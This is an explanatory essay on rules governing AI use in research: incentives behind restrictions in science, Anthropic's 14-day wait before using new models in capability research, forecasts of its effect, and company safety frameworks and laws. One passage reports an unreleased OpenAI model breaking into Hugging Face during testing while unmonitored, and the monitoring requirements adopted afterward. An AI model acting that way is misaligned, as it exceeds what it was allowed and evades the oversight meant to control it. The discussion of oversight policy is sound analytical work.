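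### Do restrictions protect science or some scientists?

These rules may not exist only to protect research. *An Interest-Group Theory of AI-Tool Governance in Science* (Berggren, forthcoming in the economics journal *Public Choice*) argues that researchers who gain little from AI may push for restrictions to hold back colleagues who gain more. Grants, jobs and places in leading journals depend largely on how researchers rank against each other, so a researcher can lose from AI even if it makes her more productive, because it may help her competitors more.

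Suppose, with invented numbers, that one grant goes to whichever of two scientists publishes more. Without AI, Anna publishes 12 papers and Ben 10, so Anna gets the grant. AI raises Anna's output to 15 and Ben's to 20. Together they publish 35 papers instead of 22, but Ben gets the grant. Anna would be better off with a ban on AI, although the two would then publish 13 fewer papers.

Berggren models the dispute as a Tullock contest, in which each side spends effort on lobbying and, in the simplest version, its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose a ban is worth 60 points to its supporters, and avoiding it is worth 40 to its opponents. If each side responds optimally to the other, the supporters spend 14.4 points and the opponents 9.6, so the ban has a 14.4/24 = 60% chance of passing. The 24 points of effort produce no research, and the ban's chance of passing depends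 on what each side stands to win or lose, regardless of whether the ban is good for science.

Berggren's theory applies best where the body making the rule has wide discretion and researchers can't easily go elsewhere, which describes a large funder better than a journal. NIH does restrict AI-written applications, while very few journals ban AI writing. But UKRI has similar power over British researchers and lets applicants use AI. Limiting the number of applications would also benefit anyone who couldn't produce them in bulk, as the theory would predict, but NIH had an obvious public reason for the limit, since reviewers have to assess every application.

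The ban on AI in peer review is much harder to explain in this way. Universities and funders agree on this restriction more than any other, yet reviewing faster with AI saves a researcher time without raising their rank. Confidentiality better explains both this ban and the rules against uploading participants' data. Most labs allow AI-written code, which can save weeks of work and give a group a large advantage over its rivals. If the rules mainly served people who gain little from AI, coding would be an obvious thing to restrict.

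Research groups fit Berggren's theory worst. Frank cannot slow down a competing lab by banning AI prose in his own, and he is an enthusiastic AI user who would presumably gain from looser rules. Assadi offers to pay for his students' AI subscriptions. However, Berggren's argument is about journals, funders, departments and professional associations, so these examples do not refute it.

Journal and conference bans on AI writing are more suspicious. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues of 2.1 million preprints, in which researchers who adopted language models posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on field and background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers. A ban would therefore take most from people who had been at a disadvantage, while native speakers would keep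 their advantage. But an editor sincerely worried about invented facts might choose the same ban.

Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed survey answers from 3,785 doctoral students in science and medicine on how comfortable they were using AI for tasks from tracking the literature to designing experiments. The students differed more in which tasks they were comfortable using AI for than in whether they were for or against AI overall. This suggests they were considering which work researchers should do themselves. But the students had volunteered for the survey, and it asked about comfort, not about which rules they would support.

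Self-interest may also work in a way that Berggren's theory does not emphasise. Ntampaka and colleagues point out that the people who write AI rules may be harmed least when the rules are wrong. They cite a 2023 test in which seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Newer detectors seem to do better, but a foreign doctoral student would still have more to fear from a rule that relies on them than a senior professor who is a native speaker. A committee without any foreign doctoral students could adopt such a rule without anyone lobbying for it.

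A direct test would compare how much the members of a rule-making committee gain from AI with how they vote, but nobody seems to have done this. Another test is whether support for a restriction falls once researchers have a tool that keeps their data private, as it should if confidentiality is the real reason for the restriction. Some British universities now provide such tools and let researchers use them for confidential work, which fits that explanation. Funders could also provide secure tools for peer review, and a funder that did so but still banned reviewers from using AI would need a reason other than confidentiality.

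## AI companies' rules on using AI in their own research

Researchers at AI companies use AI to build new AI systems, so rules on how they use it also affect how fast the technology improves, which a psychology lab's rules do not. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years AI went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at the biggest AI companies.

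Outsiders see little of this work. The best look so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose researchers spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help explained much of the difference, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check METR's conclusions.

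### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. They can keep using older models in the meantime. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), the wait does not apply to safety research, so if Anthropic considers a new model safe, staff can use it immediately for work on cybersecurity or alignment (making models do what people intend). Anthropic calls the rule an experiment. It may lengthen the wait, and it has promised to publish any changes.

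Amodei is concerned about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better AI models. He sees it as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding what was happening. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. The wait gives people time to study a newly trained model before it starts work on its successor.

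Anthropic CEO Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait than his company's 14 days, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

Outsiders can't observe when a model finished training or what it did in the next two weeks. But Anthropic has begun admitting *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors with roughly the access of an employee, who may be able to check. Without such checks, the public would have to take Anthropic's word for it, much as it had to trust biosafety committees that did not release their minutes.

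No other company seems to have adopted a wait by early December, though they had only a few days to respond. OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would rise as safety methods improved, and that developers show they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses capability thresholds. Neither measure is a waiting period. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had attributed Gemini's recent gains to self-improvement, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

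### How much time the pauses would buy

The wait was part of a wider slowdown. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

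Forecasters thought the pauses would have a much smaller effect on AI progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model lets researchers work 25% faster than the old one. If they have to wait 14 days to use it, they lose 2.8 days, because they could have done the same work with the new model in 14/1.25 = 11.2 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days. A wait therefore slows research most when each new model is a large improvement, which is also when self-improvement is most worrying.

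The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a much more detailed model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses it to estimate that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland thought the last figure was slightly too low and stressed that the others were highly uncertain.

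In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their result isn't independent confirmation. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but they concluded that his proposals would not delay superintelligence by that much.

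Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, did a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic would no longer be able to stop its AI, and that no progress would happen during each 14-day wait. Even then, the waits would add up to only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop altogether.

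Lifland responded more favorably. He considered the 14-day wait useful practice and supported most of Amodei's legislative proposals, but he wanted a longer wait and preferred limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. He also thought companies should pause this research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China.

### From one company's policy to law

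Other companies have copied Anthropic before. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first *safety framework*, a document that commits a company to particular safeguards once its models reach stated capabilities. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic did.

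Governments encouraged companies to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. There was no penalty for breaking these promises. GovAI counts 12 companies with frameworks, Anthropic and those that followed it, so at most 12 of the 20 signatories had one a year after the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft in time, promised a final version within three months and delivered it in August 2025.

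In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including their use in research. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. But each company chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards. The Public Health Service took a similar approach in 1966, when it required universities to set up review committees and left the ethical standards to them.

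The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, that calls for a safety framework. The Act gave the European Commission the power to fine them from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law came two years after Anthropic's policy, while review of research on human subjects took 21 years to get from one hospital to federal law. The AI rules became law faster partly because only a few companies were involved and most had already promised to write frameworks, so the law required little that they had not accepted in principle.

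### Three versions of one threshold

The frameworks that companies adopted differed in what they covered. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for AI research. Three other companies each had two thresholds for it, one higher than the other. The table uses the versions of their frameworks that can be compared most directly.

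| Framework | Lower threshold for AI research | Higher threshold | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Two years of average progress in one year | Stronger protection against theft at each threshold, and a written case that the model's own goals are not dangerous |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Can do the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost | Recommended security levels, stricter at the higher threshold |
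| OpenAI, April 2025 | As useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or an AI researcher better than any human | Stronger security, then a halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |

OpenAI made the most drastic promise, which was to stop, but it also set the most distant threshold, at the point where AI speeds up research about fivefold. Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling but did not require a halt when it was reached. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests how much the choice of threshold matters, though the companies measure progress over other periods and in other ways.

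These thresholds also depend on data that only the company has. Outsiders can test whether a released model helps a novice make a pathogen, but to tell whether AI has doubled the pace of a company's research, they would need access to its experiments and an estimate of how fast it would have progressed without AI.

Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to judge whether a company has crossed such a threshold. On 10 November 2026, it told prospective investors that it had reached its threshold for a doubled pace, judging by its overall progress and its expectations of future models. A week earlier, it had told them that it might soon do so. The safety report for its newest model, dated 9 November, concluded that this model had not crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both judgements can be true, because one concerned the company's direction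 and the other a single model. Anthropic may also have crossed the threshold earlier than it recognised. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Rules that changed under pressure

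Some frameworks have become looser. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had committed to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. The third version of its framework separated what Anthropic planned to do from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic blamed the change on "a collective action problem", since the total risk depends on several developers.

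*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy change, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. In a second part of the commentary, Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, listed three commitments that still seemed to matter: regular risk reports, a published safety roadmap, and approval of large capability advances by senior leaders, the board and a trust that helps to oversee the company. He concluded that the policy relies on trust in the company, because Anthropic can rewrite any of these commitments.

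Other rules became tighter, usually after something had gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In August OpenAI made close monitoring compulsory for its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, which requires about 20% extra computing. It also paused training for about two weeks and began rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

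The old framework had some effect that summer. OpenAI paused work on its Astra model because it might have reached the highest threshold for hacking ability. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, confirms that the model had reached that threshold and describes the stronger safeguards this triggered. The pause is better evidence of compliance than a published policy, but OpenAI could test for hacking ability directly, and a break-in had just made the danger vivid. The danger from using AI in AI research is slower and harder to measure, and no company is known to have stopped because a model crossed a threshold for it. Anthropic's pretraining delay came closest, but Amodei presented it as a voluntary precaution.

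### Whether restraint spreads or helps rivals

Amodei argues that one company's restraint can change the others, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This resembles the pressure DiMaggio and Powell describe from a profession whose members move between employers. Amodei adds that the approach works best if the company setting the example is also ahead of its competitors.

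The spread of frameworks supports his view, as does a more recent example. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would assess its models and safeguards. But the White House had also called for such steps across the industry, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Adopting frameworks and evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model.

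Stricter limits can put an AI company at a disadvantage, just as a strict journal can lose authors to other journals. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Like the biologists before Asilomar, they raised the alarm about their own field, but they have no agency that funds most of their research and could make caution a condition of funding. When Amodei called for a slower pace that September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). They gave up nothing by agreeing, and none of them has yet copied the wait.

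Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to pull others towards safety, which encourages its rivals to race as well. If its safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, spreading them does little to make up for a faster race. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. If Anthropic stopped and rivals a few months behind carried on, the delay would be a few months at most. Supporters of a unilateral stop reply that it would also alert the public and governments, an effect none of the forecasts measures.

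If the forecasters are right that a 14-day wait delays a company by only a few weeks over several years, rivals gain little from its restraint and could adopt the same rule with little delay, but the rule also does little for safety. A wait long enough to improve safety much would be harder for one company to keep alone, which is presumably why Amodei wants Congress to impose it. He argues that one company abandoning its safeguards could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

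David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, meaning an industry leader's use of regulation against its competitors. Amodei had written that the rules Anthropic supports fall only or mainly on the leading companies. But Sacks said a sample bill Anthropic circulated in Congress covered models trained with 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, and only the EU uses 10^25. Sacks added that the bill also counted later training toward the threshold, so a start-up adapting an existing model could face audits designed for Anthropic. Sacks's figures are a good argument for a higher threshold, but they don't explain why Anthropic would also volunteer for a rule that binds only itself.

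Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. If the company wrote the 14-day wait into its published framework, California's law would require it to observe the wait, though it could still change the framework if it published its reasons.
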